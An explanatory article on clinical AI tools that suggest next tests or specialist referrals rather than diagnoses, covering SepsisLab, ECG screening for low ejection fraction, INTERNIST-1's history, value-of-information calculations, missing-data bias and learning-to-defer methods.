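# AI decision support that prompts clinicians to order tests or consult specialists

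## What does it mean for a medical AI tool to suggest a next step instead of a diagnosis?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. The most familiar AI tools of this kind use the information already in a patient's record to produce a diagnosis, or the probability of one. Others suggest an action, such as ordering a blood test, getting a scan or calling a specialist. Such a suggestion is called a prompt, which here does not mean the text a user types into a language model. Both kinds of tool can run on the same algorithm, and much of the argument about prompts is about how different the two really are.

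### Where the software enters

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides a diagnostic decision into four stages. The clinician first forms hypotheses from an initial look at the patient and the record. She then gathers data, mostly by ordering tests relevant to the most likely hypotheses. Third, she checks the hypotheses against the results, dropping some and sometimes adding others. Finally, she makes a decision, which need not be a diagnosis. The clinicians in the study chose between treating, gathering more information and waiting to see how the illness developed. Because a clinician can decide to gather more information, the stages can repeat. *DxDirector*, a 2026 paper on a language model for diagnosis, similarly describes diagnosis as repeated rounds of hypotheses, tests and refinement.

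Zhang and colleagues studied sepsis, in which the body's response to infection causes organ failure that can kill within hours. They interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the sepsis module in Epic, their hospital's electronic record system. The module computes a risk score from the patient's record and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. It comes in at the fourth stage, often after a clinician has formed a hypothesis and ordered tests. All six interviewees ignored it. One emergency physician said the alerts came three to four hours after the doctors' own diagnoses, because many of the numbers the model uses don't exist yet when a doctor first sees a patient. Another said the score had not helped with deciding what to do next.

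The six participants were recruited through acquaintances and discussed one product for one disease, so their accounts cannot show where medical AI in general enters the decision process. The researchers saw a similar pattern in earlier work, though they did not count systems. In their reading, AI typically predicts an outcome from the available data, while clinicians often hold off and look for evidence that would settle a hypothesis. There is a technical reason for this, which is that a model that maps a record to an outcome can return an answer even when the record contains little data, but needs a further computation to work out which missing result would change that answer. SepsisLab, the prototype that Zhang and colleagues built in response, adds this step and lists the laboratory tests that would most reduce the uncertainty of its prediction.

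### One patient, three outputs

A 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The cause could be in her lungs, heart or blood. A nurse records a routine electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity. One possible cause is a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main chamber pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, measures this share. *Prediction of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction Using an Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Lee and Jung, 2026) calls the scan the reference standard, but notes that cost, time, equipment and the need for expertise may limit its routine use in emergency departments. AI models can find signs of a low ejection fraction in the ECG alone. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of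 left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of such models as screening, and as triage for confirmatory tests.

Software built on a model like this could show the physician the label "low ejection fraction," which she can only accept or reject.

The tool could instead show the clinician a risk score and interrupt her with an alert when the score is high. A probability such as 40% gives more information than a label, but it still concerns the diagnosis, and she must work out what to do next. One of the sepsis clinicians doubted that a score of 90% rather than 10% would change the decision.

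The tool could instead suggest that the physician consider an echocardiogram or call cardiology. Such a suggestion is part of the data-gathering stage. If the physician follows it, she bases her decision on a measurement or a colleague's examination, and the algorithm's own estimate matters much less.

Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, studied clinicians who had used a tool that suggests a follow-up test in a primary care trial. A deep learning algorithm analysed patients' ECGs. If the result was positive, the clinician received an email suggesting an echocardiogram. Negative results went into the record without an email.

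The email is based on a classification. The algorithm turns the tracing into a number, a threshold turns the number into "positive" or "negative", and a positive result leads to advice to scan. Any clinician who receives the email can infer the label. Suggesting a scan instead of showing the label changes the wording and what the clinician is invited to do, but not which patients the algorithm selects or how accurately it selects them. SepsisLab's list of tests also starts from a risk prediction.

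### What a flag is worth

Demilade Adedinsewo and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested an ECG algorithm on 1,606 emergency patients who had come in short of breath and also had an echocardiogram within 30 days, according to HealthDay. The patients' median age was 68, according to NEJM Journal Watch. HCPLive reports that the algorithm detected an ejection fraction below 50% with a sensitivity of 63%, a specificity of 91% and a positive predictive value of 62%.

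Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a tool flags. If the woman's ejection fraction is below 50%, the tool has a 63% chance of flagging her. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool doesn't flag. If her heart pumps normally, she has a 91% chance of getting no flag. Her physician doesn't yet know whether her ejection fraction is low, but can use the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Once the tool flags her, the chance that her ejection fraction is low is 62%.

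These three figures are consistent only if about 19% of the patients had the condition. Among 1,000 such patients, 190 have a low ejection fraction, and the tool flags 120 of them and misses 70. It also flags 73 of the 810 others, so 120 of its 193 flags are correct. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 32 correct flags and 86 false ones per 1,000 patients, a positive predictive value of 27%. Low values occur in practice. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation*, a 2025 review, reports that an ECG model validated in a European population had a positive predictive value of 39.9%, although 96% of the patients the model did not flag were free of the condition.

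"Threshold" can mean two things here. One is the risk score above which a tool issues a prompt. Lowering that score would catch some of the 70 missed patients but add to the 73 false flags. The other is the probability of disease above which a clinician would treat. Suppose the woman's physician wants to be 90% sure of heart failure before starting drug treatment. After the flag, the probability is 62%. An echocardiogram could raise it above 90% or lower it towards zero, which is the basic reason to suggest the scan.

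Someone must also choose what counts as a low ejection fraction. When Adedinsewo and colleagues set the limit at 35% or less, sensitivity rose to 74% and specificity fell to 87%. A suggestion to consider an echocardiogram doesn't by itself show the physician that limit or the score that triggers the prompt.

### Ways of going wrong with advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without weighing the evidence against it. The physician shows this bias if she reads "low ejection fraction" and stops considering pneumonia, despite the woman's fever. Acting on wrong automated advice is an error of commission, such as starting heart-failure drugs for a heart that pumps normally. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. If the woman is one of the 70 whom the tool misses, no message appears, and nobody orders the scan that her swollen ankles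 called for. Under-reliance means dismissing correct automated advice, as when the physician deletes a correct flag because the last few were false.

When a tool suggests a next step instead of a diagnosis, a clinician who acts on a false alarm orders an unnecessary scan, where a false diagnosis might have led to unnecessary drugs. The scan is usually less harmful. The change does not affect errors of omission, in which a clinician misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, since the clinician sees no message with either kind of tool.

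Bad advice is also harder to recognize when the tool suggests a next step. An echocardiogram can refute a diagnosis of a weak heart, but a normal result does not show that ordering the scan was a mistake, since a physician facing a 62% chance of a weak heart could reasonably want one. The suggestion can also be poor even when the algorithm classifies the ECG correctly. Barry and colleagues spoke to 29 clinicians from ten care teams, five that had followed the emails most and five that had followed them least. One clinician had received emails about patients with known heart disease and, after the first couple, "started almost disregarding" them. Another had received one for a patient with end-stage liver failure and wondered whether "valid" and "correct" were the same thing in such a case. A third was glad of the notification and would have missed the diagnosis without it.

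### The "Greek Oracle"

The idea of software that chooses the next question dates to a 1968 paper by G. Anthony Gorry of MIT, according to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010). Gorry described a function that would select the best next question by its financial cost, its risk to the patient or the information it would yield. INTERNIST-1, a program for general internal medicine that Miller helped build at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, took a similar approach.

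Miller reprints a session with INTERNIST-1 on a published case. The user typed in 50 findings that the patient had and 15 that she lacked, all in the program's vocabulary. INTERNIST-1 narrowed the problem to two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. It requested her blood lipids, because high cholesterol would favour the cirrhosis, and then requested information about her skin and blood count. A liver biopsy often distinguishes such diseases better than anything else, but the designers had programmed INTERNIST-1 to use up the history and physical examination before requesting expensive or dangerous tests. It settled on the hepatitis without requesting a biopsy.

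INTERNIST-1 prompted for next steps, starting with safe and inexpensive ones, but its makers still came to think they had built the wrong kind of tool. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that an over-ambitious model of decision support had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic expert systems. Shortliffe summarised their complaint a year later in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*. Under the oracle model, a physician asks the program for advice, answers its questions and otherwise defers to it. This wastes the physician's skill as an observer and gives her too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case. Miller remarks that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when they face a difficult case. A full INTERNIST-1 analysis also took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time.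 *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had already observed that few programs, if any, were active as consultants to physicians.

Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-1, kept its medical knowledge and gave the physician control of the session. The physician could enter a possible diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the findings not yet mentioned that would be good to check next to help confirm it. This took seconds to a few minutes. QMR's sales eventually faltered, which Miller attributes to inadequate user training. Other diagnostic programs, such as DXplain and Isabel, performed about as well as expert consensus but had limited impact on patient care, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational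 diagnostic AI* (2026).

The oracle critique can therefore apply to a tool whether it gives an answer or suggests a next step. INTERNIST-1 was an oracle because it controlled the interaction, and an unsolicited email that suggests one test is closer to INTERNIST-1 than to QMR in that respect.

### The hopes behind the newer design

People favour next-step prompts partly because they hope physicians will get better information. If a prompt led the physician to order a scan, she could base her decision about the 68-year-old on a measured ejection fraction, whereas a diagnostic label would give her only an inference from the ECG. How much she gains depends on whether she would have ordered the scan anyway, as she may well have done for a breathless patient of that age.

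Proponents also hope that physicians will be less likely to accept a diagnosis blindly, because a scan provides independent evidence that can contradict the algorithm. But physicians may still accept the suggestion to scan without thinking. The clinicians whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed had the opposite habit of ignoring their alerts.

People also hope that the clinician will still make the decision. One of those interviewees objected that the sepsis module "tries to just make a decision", and another wanted help with "knowing what to order and when". The emails that Barry and colleagues studied let clinicians decide whether to order the echocardiogram, but those who neither ordered it nor gave a reason for rejecting it received further emails.

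## How does a system work out which test to suggest?

A physician orders a test because the result might change what she does next. The value of information is how much better the expected outcome becomes if she knows the result before she decides. Most algorithms that suggest tests calculate something easier instead, usually how much a result would reduce uncertainty, which can lead them to suggest a different test.

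### What a result is worth

A simple example is a disease with one treatment and one test. Treating a sick patient gains 4 units of health, treating a healthy one loses 1 through side effects, and leaving a patient untreated counts as zero. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains 4p and loses 1 − p on average, so it does more good than harm on average when p is above 20%. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

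Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have the disease. Treating 1,000 of them would gain 400 units for the 100 sick patients and lose 900 for the rest, so without a test the physician should treat nobody. If she tests them all, 80 of the sick and 90 of the healthy get a positive result. The probability of disease among those 170 people is 47%, which is above the 20% threshold for treatment, and treating them gains 320 units and loses 90. The test is therefore worth 230 units per 1,000 patients, or 0.23 each. If its price, delay and discomfort add up to more than 0.23 units per patient, she shouldn't order it.

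Now suppose that only 1% have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, 8 of the 10 who are sick and 99 of the 990 who are healthy test positive, so a positive result raises the probability of disease to 7.5%. Treating those 107 people would gain 32 units and lose 99. The physician does best to treat nobody whatever the result, so the test has no value.

The test still reduces uncertainty. Shannon entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is zero when the answer is certain and one bit when the chances are even. At a starting probability of 1%, the test lowers the entropy from 0.081 bits to an average of 0.062, about a quarter less. An algorithm that ranks tests by expected entropy reduction would give it a positive score, although no result could change the treatment.

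The 10% case shows the opposite mismatch between reducing uncertainty and improving a decision. A positive result there leaves the physician less certain than before, since 47% is close to even odds, but it is the only result that changes what she does.

The same test has a different value at each starting probability:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value per patient |
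|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 0.23 |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 97% | 47% | 0 |

The test is useful only if the starting probability is between about 3% and 53%. Above that range, even a negative result leaves the probability above the treatment threshold. The test is most valuable at 20%, where the physician has no reason to prefer either treating or not treating.

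This calculation requires numbers for the benefit of treatment and the harm of overtreatment, and clinicians may not agree on them. It also gets much harder when a test is relevant to ten diseases instead of one. Entropy can be calculated from the probabilities alone, which is probably a large part of its appeal to software developers.

### One test ahead or several

In active sensing, an algorithm chooses which missing measurement to request next. Much of the machine learning literature calls this active feature acquisition, where a "feature" is any input to a model, such as a laboratory result. von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, trace the problem to early work on the value of information in economics and decision science. They describe a system in which one part selects the tests and another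 makes a prediction from whatever results have come in.

The simplest method is to score each available test, request the best one, and repeat once the result arrives. Researchers call this myopic because it ignores what a result would make possible later. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example of how it fails. Suppose the budget covers two ordinary tests. Test A gives no information about the disease itself, but shows whether test B or test C will settle the diagnosis. Test D uses the whole budget and is right 75% of the time. A myopic algorithm gives A no value and picks D. An algorithm that plans two steps ahead picks A, then B or C depending on the result, and gets every case right. A physician does something similar when she asks about recent travel before choosing which infections to test for.

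Planning ahead takes more computation. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing these methods, leaves open whether the extra computation is justified. SepsisLab, the prototype developed from the sepsis interviews, looks one step ahead.

### From an ignored alert to SepsisLab

Zhang and colleagues asked their six clinicians to recall a recent sepsis case and explain how they had decided. The alerts arrived late and came with a score that the clinicians couldn't interpret, and some obvious cases scored lower than less obvious ones. A screen in Epic's software broke the score down by factor, but only one of the six knew about it. Several also complained of false alarms. One would have been content with software that "simply tells me to think about it".

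The researchers concluded that a better tool would forecast the risk of sepsis hours ahead, show how uncertain the forecast was, and suggest which tests to run. Sepsis needs fast treatment, but a blood culture, which Zhang and colleagues call the gold standard test, takes at least eight hours.

*SepsisLab* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper by an overlapping team, sets out the algorithm, which starts with the gaps in a patient's record. When a patient arrives, the hospital has her heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and a few other readings, but no laboratory results. A neural network estimates each missing value as a range, with a mean and a standard deviation. To train it, the researchers hid known values and penalised the network more for larger errors. They then trained it further to estimate how far off its guesses were likely to be.

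A second network uses the readings and the estimates to compute the probability that the patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. An error in an estimate affects this probability. The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the estimate is and how steeply the predicted risk changes with that input. Yin and colleagues call the result propagated uncertainty.

Suppose the network estimates a patient's lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 units, and each unit moves her predicted risk by 8 percentage points. Lactate then contributes 12 points of spread to the predicted risk. Her sodium has a standard deviation of 4 units, but each unit moves the risk by only half a point, so sodium contributes 2 points. If the two are unrelated, the combined spread is the square root of 12² + 2², or about 12.2 points. Measuring her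 lactate would reduce the spread to 2 points, while measuring her sodium would reduce it only to 12, so the system ranks lactate first.

SepsisLab ranks tests by the same logic. For each missing test, it multiplies the square of the risk curve's slope by the square of the estimate's standard deviation. It then adds a term for correlation with the other missing values, because a lactate result, for example, can also narrow the estimate of another missing value. The slope describes the curve only near the current estimate, and a neural network's curve can bend sharply. During training, the researchers therefore searched within two standard deviations of each estimate for the point where a straight line fitted the curve worst, and penalised the network for the gap. This made the curve straighter within that range.

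The ranking doesn't account for whether a test would change treatment. If a physician would start antibiotics at a risk of 20%, a patient with a predicted risk of 60%, give or take 12 points, will get them wherever in that range her true risk lies. For another patient at 22%, give or take 4, the range is much narrower but includes the threshold, so a test could decide whether he gets treated. An algorithm that prioritizes the widest range would put the first patient ahead of the second. Yin and colleagues aim the suggestions at patients who are potentially at high risk, which rules out some pointless tests for low-risk patients but none for high-risk patients. A laboratory result also cannot help with a decision that a clinician has already made.

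Zhang and colleagues describe a slightly different trigger, which recommends more tests when the entropy of the predicted risk passes a set limit. Entropy depends only on the risk and peaks at 50%, so a patient with a predicted risk of 50% would set off the trigger even if every test result were already in. Propagated uncertainty would be zero for that patient.

### What the clinician sees

The prototype adds a panel to the patient's record. A list shows each patient's risk in green, yellow or red. For the chosen patient, a solid line traces the risk so far, a dashed line continues it into the coming hours, and a grey band around the line marks the uncertainty. A bar chart ranks up to five missing laboratory tests by how much each would narrow the band.

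The clinician can click on one or more tests, and a red line and band appear to show how the forecast would be likely to change. Since nobody has run the test yet, the software simulates the result. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, it draws 500 possible values for the missing test and averages the uncertainty that would remain after each. The clinician can then compare the likely benefit of a lactate test with that of a white cell count before drawing any blood.

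### How well it worked on stored records

Yin and colleagues tested SepsisLab on patient records from two public intensive care databases, MIMIC-III (21,686 patients) and AmsterdamUMCdb (6,560), and from Ohio State University's medical centre (85,181). They hid the laboratory results, predicted sepsis every hour, and let the algorithm reveal up to 8% of the hidden values. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

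| Records | 8% revealed at random | 8% chosen by SepsisLab | All recorded results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.837 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.849 |
| Ohio State | 0.811 | 0.929 | 0.934 |

The model performed almost as well with a few well-chosen results as with everything in the record. Its advantage over other deliberate ways of choosing tests was smaller. A version that kept SepsisLab's ranking but used an earlier method to straighten the risk curve came within 1.3 to 1.7 points of SepsisLab on all three datasets. Between 29% and 35% of the patients had sepsis, far more than in an emergency department, so the positive predictive value would be lower in ordinary use.

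Zhang and colleagues also used MIMIC-III and the same type of network, and reported an AUROC of 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with 9.6% of them and 0.90 with all of them. The pattern is the same in the other paper, but its AUROC with all results available was lower, at 0.837. A gap of six points on the same database means that the absolute figures depend heavily on how each team set up the task.

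According to ScienceBlog, adding 8% more data cut the propagated uncertainty by 70% and contributed to an 11% improvement in accuracy. Neither figure appears in the text of the SepsisLab paper, which shows uncertainty falling in a set of graphs but gives no percentage. The closest results to the 11% are from the Ohio State records, where AUROC rose by 10.6 points as the share of revealed values went from 2% to 8%, and SepsisLab beat random choice by 11.8 points. On the two public databases, both differences were between 4 and 5 points. AUROC measures ranking, so a rise of 11 points does not mean that 11% more patients get the right diagnosis.

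Zhang and colleagues ran the clinical evaluation with the same six clinicians. Each spent about half an hour with the prototype and ten stored patients, five of whom had turned out to have sepsis, and talked through what they saw. All six liked the test suggestions, which they said fitted the way they already worked. A nurse thought a suggested test would be a more realistic flag in intensive care than the existing alert, because "it's telling you something". One physician warned against showing too much at once, and another's approval depended on the model proving "good and consistent". A third said he would simply order any labs the model needed, although he had no way of knowing whether the suggestion was good.

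The six clinicians had helped shape the design, and they judged it without a patient present. The study did not measure whether they diagnosed sepsis sooner or ordered better tests.

Neither paper tested SepsisLab's effect on patients or reported results from its use in live care. Yin and colleagues show the system inside Ohio State's Epic records and mention recruiting clinicians to measure clinical outcomes and satisfaction, but report no findings. Ohio State Alumni Magazine's *Smarter AI supports clearer choices in patient care* describes the tool as putting the physician "in the driver's seat" and also reports no findings.

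### The test that nobody ran

In simulations on stored records, the algorithm may select a test that no doctor ordered, so there is no result to reveal. This happens often. In all three SepsisLab datasets, about nine in ten lactate values were missing. Adding more patients won't fix this problem.

When SepsisLab selected a test that the hospital hadn't run at that hour, Yin and colleagues filled in an estimate based on the patient's other results. The software treated this estimate as a measurement, so its uncertainty fell even though nobody had learned anything new about the patient. The estimates could also make AUROC lower than it would otherwise have been, since a real result might have helped the prediction more. The published AUROC figures combine real and estimated results, so a reader can't tell how large either effect is.

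Estimates do more damage than they would if the gaps were accidental, because doctors order tests for reasons. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. If a laboratory machine breaks down and loses a day's results, the values are missing completely at random, because the loss has nothing to do with the patients. If doctors order troponin, a blood test for heart damage, for everyone over 50 with chest pain, the values are "missing at random" in the technical sense, because the record includes the age and symptoms that explain the gaps. If a doctor orders troponin because the patient looks grey and sweaty, and nobody writes that down, the values are missing not at random.

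Relying only on data from tested patients can greatly exaggerate how many cases an algorithm would find. Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients with chest pain and test the 200 who look ill. Of those 200, 60 are having a heart attack, as are 16 of the 800 they don't test. If the records don't show how ill the patients looked, an algorithm will learn from the tested group that 30% of such patients have heart attacks. A simulation that applies this rate to the untested patients will show the algorithm finding 240 more cases, 15 times the real number.

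von Kleist and colleagues set out what has to hold before anyone can estimate, from old records, how a test-choosing algorithm would perform. One assumption is that the record contains every reason that influenced the doctors' orders. Another is that the test itself doesn't change the patient's condition. That is plausible for a blood sample but less so for coronary angiography, an invasive scan of the heart's arteries that can cause bleeding or infection. If both assumptions fail, the records cannot give an answer, however many there are. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) adds a requirement of coverage: doctors must have run each test on enough patients of each kind. If no one ever scanned a young woman with mild symptoms, her records can't show what a scan would have found.

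Two common shortcuts give biased results, according to von Kleist and colleagues. One is to fill gaps with averages or predicted values, roughly as the SepsisLab simulation did. The other is to bar the algorithm from requesting tests that are missing from the record, without correcting for the distortion this causes. Von Kleist and colleagues propose a correction in which the algorithm still chooses only among recorded results, but patients who had a test that doctors seldom gave to people like them count for more, because they represent similar patients who weren't tested. In experiments on synthetic data, this used the records more efficiently, and the uncorrected methods led to wrong conclusions about how well algorithms performed. A companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023), extends the method to real data, but the researchers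 created the gaps themselves so that they could check their estimates against the true values.

Gaps in the training records also distort what an algorithm learns. In the example from Rezvan and colleagues, the best plan is to run test A and then either B or C, depending on A's result. Suppose the second test's result is missing from a share m of the records. An algorithm that ignores the gaps has to guess whenever that result is missing, so it learns that starting with A leads to the right answer with probability 1 − m/2. Once m exceeds one half, this probability falls below the 75% for test D, and the algorithm learns to prefer D. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't correct the mistake.

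Training only on patients who had every test would leave researchers with too few patients. If each of 18 tests were missing independently from 30% of records, fewer than 2 records in 1,000 would be complete. Rezvan and colleagues had more success with a model that generates plausible values for the missing results, which often recovered the lost performance across eight datasets. Their proof that this works assumes that values are missing completely at random, which is rarely true of hospital records.

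### Putting a price on the next test

SepsisLab's ranking has no term for cost. A test that narrows the band by 5 points ranks above one that narrows it by 4, even if the first test costs ten times as much. The simulation also assumed that laboratory results would come back within the hour, so it applied no penalty for waiting.

Other methods build these burdens into the objective, the quantity that the algorithm tries to minimise. One common way is to set a fixed budget per patient and have the algorithm make the best prediction it can within that limit. Another is to add the expected harm of a wrong diagnosis to the burden of the tests, with the burden multiplied by a weight. The weight sets how much expense or discomfort is acceptable to avoid one error. Someone has to choose it, and the choice determines how many tests the software suggests.

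Money is the easiest cost to enter. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) priced 30 groups of tests at Medicare's 2026 rates, from nothing for vital signs to $80.46, with a full workup at $408.80. One of its methods spent only 6.6% of that sum and had a macro-F1 of 0.180 across 21 conditions, where 1 would mean finding every case of every condition with no false alarms. The low spending is hard to judge without the macro-F1 for a full workup.

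The same sum can include a test's invasiveness. In an example from von Kleist and colleagues, a patient has chest pain and a troponin test costs $100. They set the figure for angiography far above its price to account for the chance of injuring the patient.

Delay, by contrast, reduces the benefit of the treatment that follows. In the first example, where the starting probability is 30%, treating at once is worth 0.50 units per patient. Testing first and treating only patients who test positive is worth 0.89 if the result is immediate. If waiting for the result halves the benefit of treatment, testing first is worth only 0.41, even though the test is just as accurate and reduces uncertainty by the same amount. In that case, the physician should treat straight away.

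*SCOPE-AD* (Yu, Koychev and colleagues, 2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, shows how much a price term can change the suggestions. It used records from 2,218 research volunteers to sort people into those with normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The system, in which a language model carries out the plan, could request any of seven kinds of evidence, from a $50 set of cognitive tests to a $2,975 brain scan, and could stop at any point. It reached a macro-F1 of 77.7% at an average cost of $50.46 per person. Giving it every available result raised the score by 1.89 points and the cost to $5,889. ACTMED, which selects the tests expected to reduce uncertainty most, spent $3,172 per person and scored 68.4%.

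The comparison with ACTMED fits the worked example, but the two systems also differ in how they turn results into a diagnosis, so the choice of tests may not explain the whole gap. SCOPE-AD's policy was much simpler than the method that produced it. Cognitive tests made up 99.8% of its requests, so in practice it ordered the $50 test and stopped. It still scored 74.3% when the researchers allowed it nothing else. The system could request only tests that the volunteers had actually taken, a kind of restriction that von Kleist and colleagues warn about. Its objective rewards the right label and penalizes confusing Alzheimer's disease with normal cognition more than confusing it with mild impairment. It doesn't include what a doctor would do differently after a brain scan, which is what the scan's value to a patient depends on.

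## How does a system decide that a case should go to a specialist?

A specialist's opinion, like a test result, costs money and may change what happens to the patient. Under the simplest referral rule, the system refers a patient when the expected loss from its own mistakes would be higher than the cost of referral, whichever answer it gave. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper, and use "deferral" for passing a case to a human instead of answering it.

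### When every answer costs too much

Suppose that a missed disease carries a penalty of 10, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.3, and that a model estimates the probability of disease as p. The expected penalty is 10p for answering "no disease" and 1 − p for answering "disease". The system chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty, so it refers the case when p is between 3% and 70%. At 2%, "no disease" has an expected penalty of 0.2, so the system gives that answer. At 20%, "disease" has the lower expected penalty of the two answers, but its 0.8 exceeds the 0.3 for referral, so the system refers the case.

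The band is lopsided because the penalty for a miss is ten times the penalty for a false alarm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the rule for any table of error penalties. When both errors have a penalty of 1, the band is symmetrical, and a referral penalty of 0.2 sends everyone between 20% and 80% to the specialist. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to show that the system only has to determine whether the patient falls below, inside or above the band, not the exact probability. Probabilities of 88% and 96% therefore lead to the same decision.

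Errors in the predicted probability matter near the edge of the band. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. If a model predicts a 2% chance of illness for a group of patients of whom 6% are ill, the system clears them at an expected loss of 0.6 each, twice the loss from referring them.

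The calculation so far assumes that the specialist makes no errors. If her errors add an average loss of 0.2 per case, the total loss from referral is 0.5, and the referral band shrinks to between 5% and 50%. The loss from referral can also vary from patient to patient, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). It is higher for a referral that requires a day's travel than for one down the corridor.

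### Learning to defer

The average loss of 0.2 from specialists' errors hides large differences between cases. Suppose two patients have eye scans and each has a 20% probability of disease, so the system's best answer has an expected loss of 0.8. One scan is sharp and shows a rare pattern that specialists recognise at once. Their errors on such scans have an expected loss of 0.1, and adding 0.3 for the referral itself gives 0.4. The other scan is blurred, and specialists misread such scans often enough that their expected loss is 0.7, which brings the total for referral to 1.0. Chow's rule with an average specialist would refer both patients, although referral raises the expected loss for the patient with the blurred scan from 0.8 to 1.0.

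A system that uses the average expected loss of referral for every case can also fail to refer a patient whom a specialist would help. At a 60% probability of disease, answering "disease" has an expected loss of 0.4, which is less than the average of 0.5 for referral, so the system doesn't refer. But if specialists almost never misread this kind of scan, and their errors contribute 0.05 to the loss, referring this patient has an expected loss of 0.35, so the system should refer.

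Learning to defer replaces the average with an estimate for each case. It compares the system's likely error on this patient with this human's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a way to train such a system. The classifier has one output for each diagnosis and an extra one that means "defer". Training rewards it, as usual, for putting weight on the correct diagnosis. Training also rewards it for putting weight on "defer", but only in cases that the human got right.

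With enough data and a flexible enough model, the weight on each diagnosis becomes proportional to its probability, and the weight on "defer" becomes proportional to the chance that the human is right. If the leading diagnosis is 70% likely and the human is right on 80% of similar cases, "defer" has the largest weight and the case goes to the human. If the leading diagnosis is 90% likely, the system answers. This version treats all errors as equally bad.

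Researchers can't easily minimise the number of mistakes directly because it changes in jumps, so they use the training score as a stand-in. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising their stand-in leads to the right decisions if the model can represent every possible rule, but real models can't. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposes a different stand-in. For certain restricted families of models, minimising it will find a combination of model and human that makes no errors, if the family contains one.

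Each training case must include the patient's data, the true answer and a human opinion. Specialists' time makes those opinions expensive. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) designed methods that choose which cases to show the human, so that fewer opinions are needed. They also analysed the benefit of training the diagnostic model to do well on cases where the human is weak, even if that makes it worse on patients whom the human would judge correctly.

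The system learns which errors a particular person or group makes. If a new consultant is weak on cases that her predecessor read well, the system will keep sending her those cases until someone collects her opinions and retrains it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) treats each expert as a separate option with its own cost. This lets a system choose between, say, a cardiologist and a lung specialist, but it needs separate data for each expert added.

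A full queue causes a different problem, because waiting raises the cost of referral while the rule stays the same. In the first example, if delay raises the cost from 0.5 to 0.8, only patients between 8% and 20% are worth referring. Above a cost of about 0.91, no patient is worth referring, because the expected cost of the system's better answer is never higher than that. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that caps the share of cases a system may pass on. A cap stops the queue from growing without limit, but one set for an average week will be too high when half the specialists are on holiday.

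### Lists of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction gives a system another trigger for referral. The system lists possible diagnoses rather than giving just one, and the list is guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis for at least a chosen share of patients, such as 90%.

To set it up, a hospital might take 99 past patients with known diagnoses and record the probability that the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 90th, say 15%, as the cutoff. For every new patient, the system lists each diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the probability the model gives to her true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so that diagnosis has at least a 90% chance of being listed. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the lists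 are longer.

A system can answer when the list has one diagnosis and refer the case when it has several or none. For the breathless 68-year-old, the model might give pneumonia 50%, heart failure 35% and anaemia 10%. The list would contain pneumonia and heart failure, so the system would call for a specialist or a test to distinguish them.

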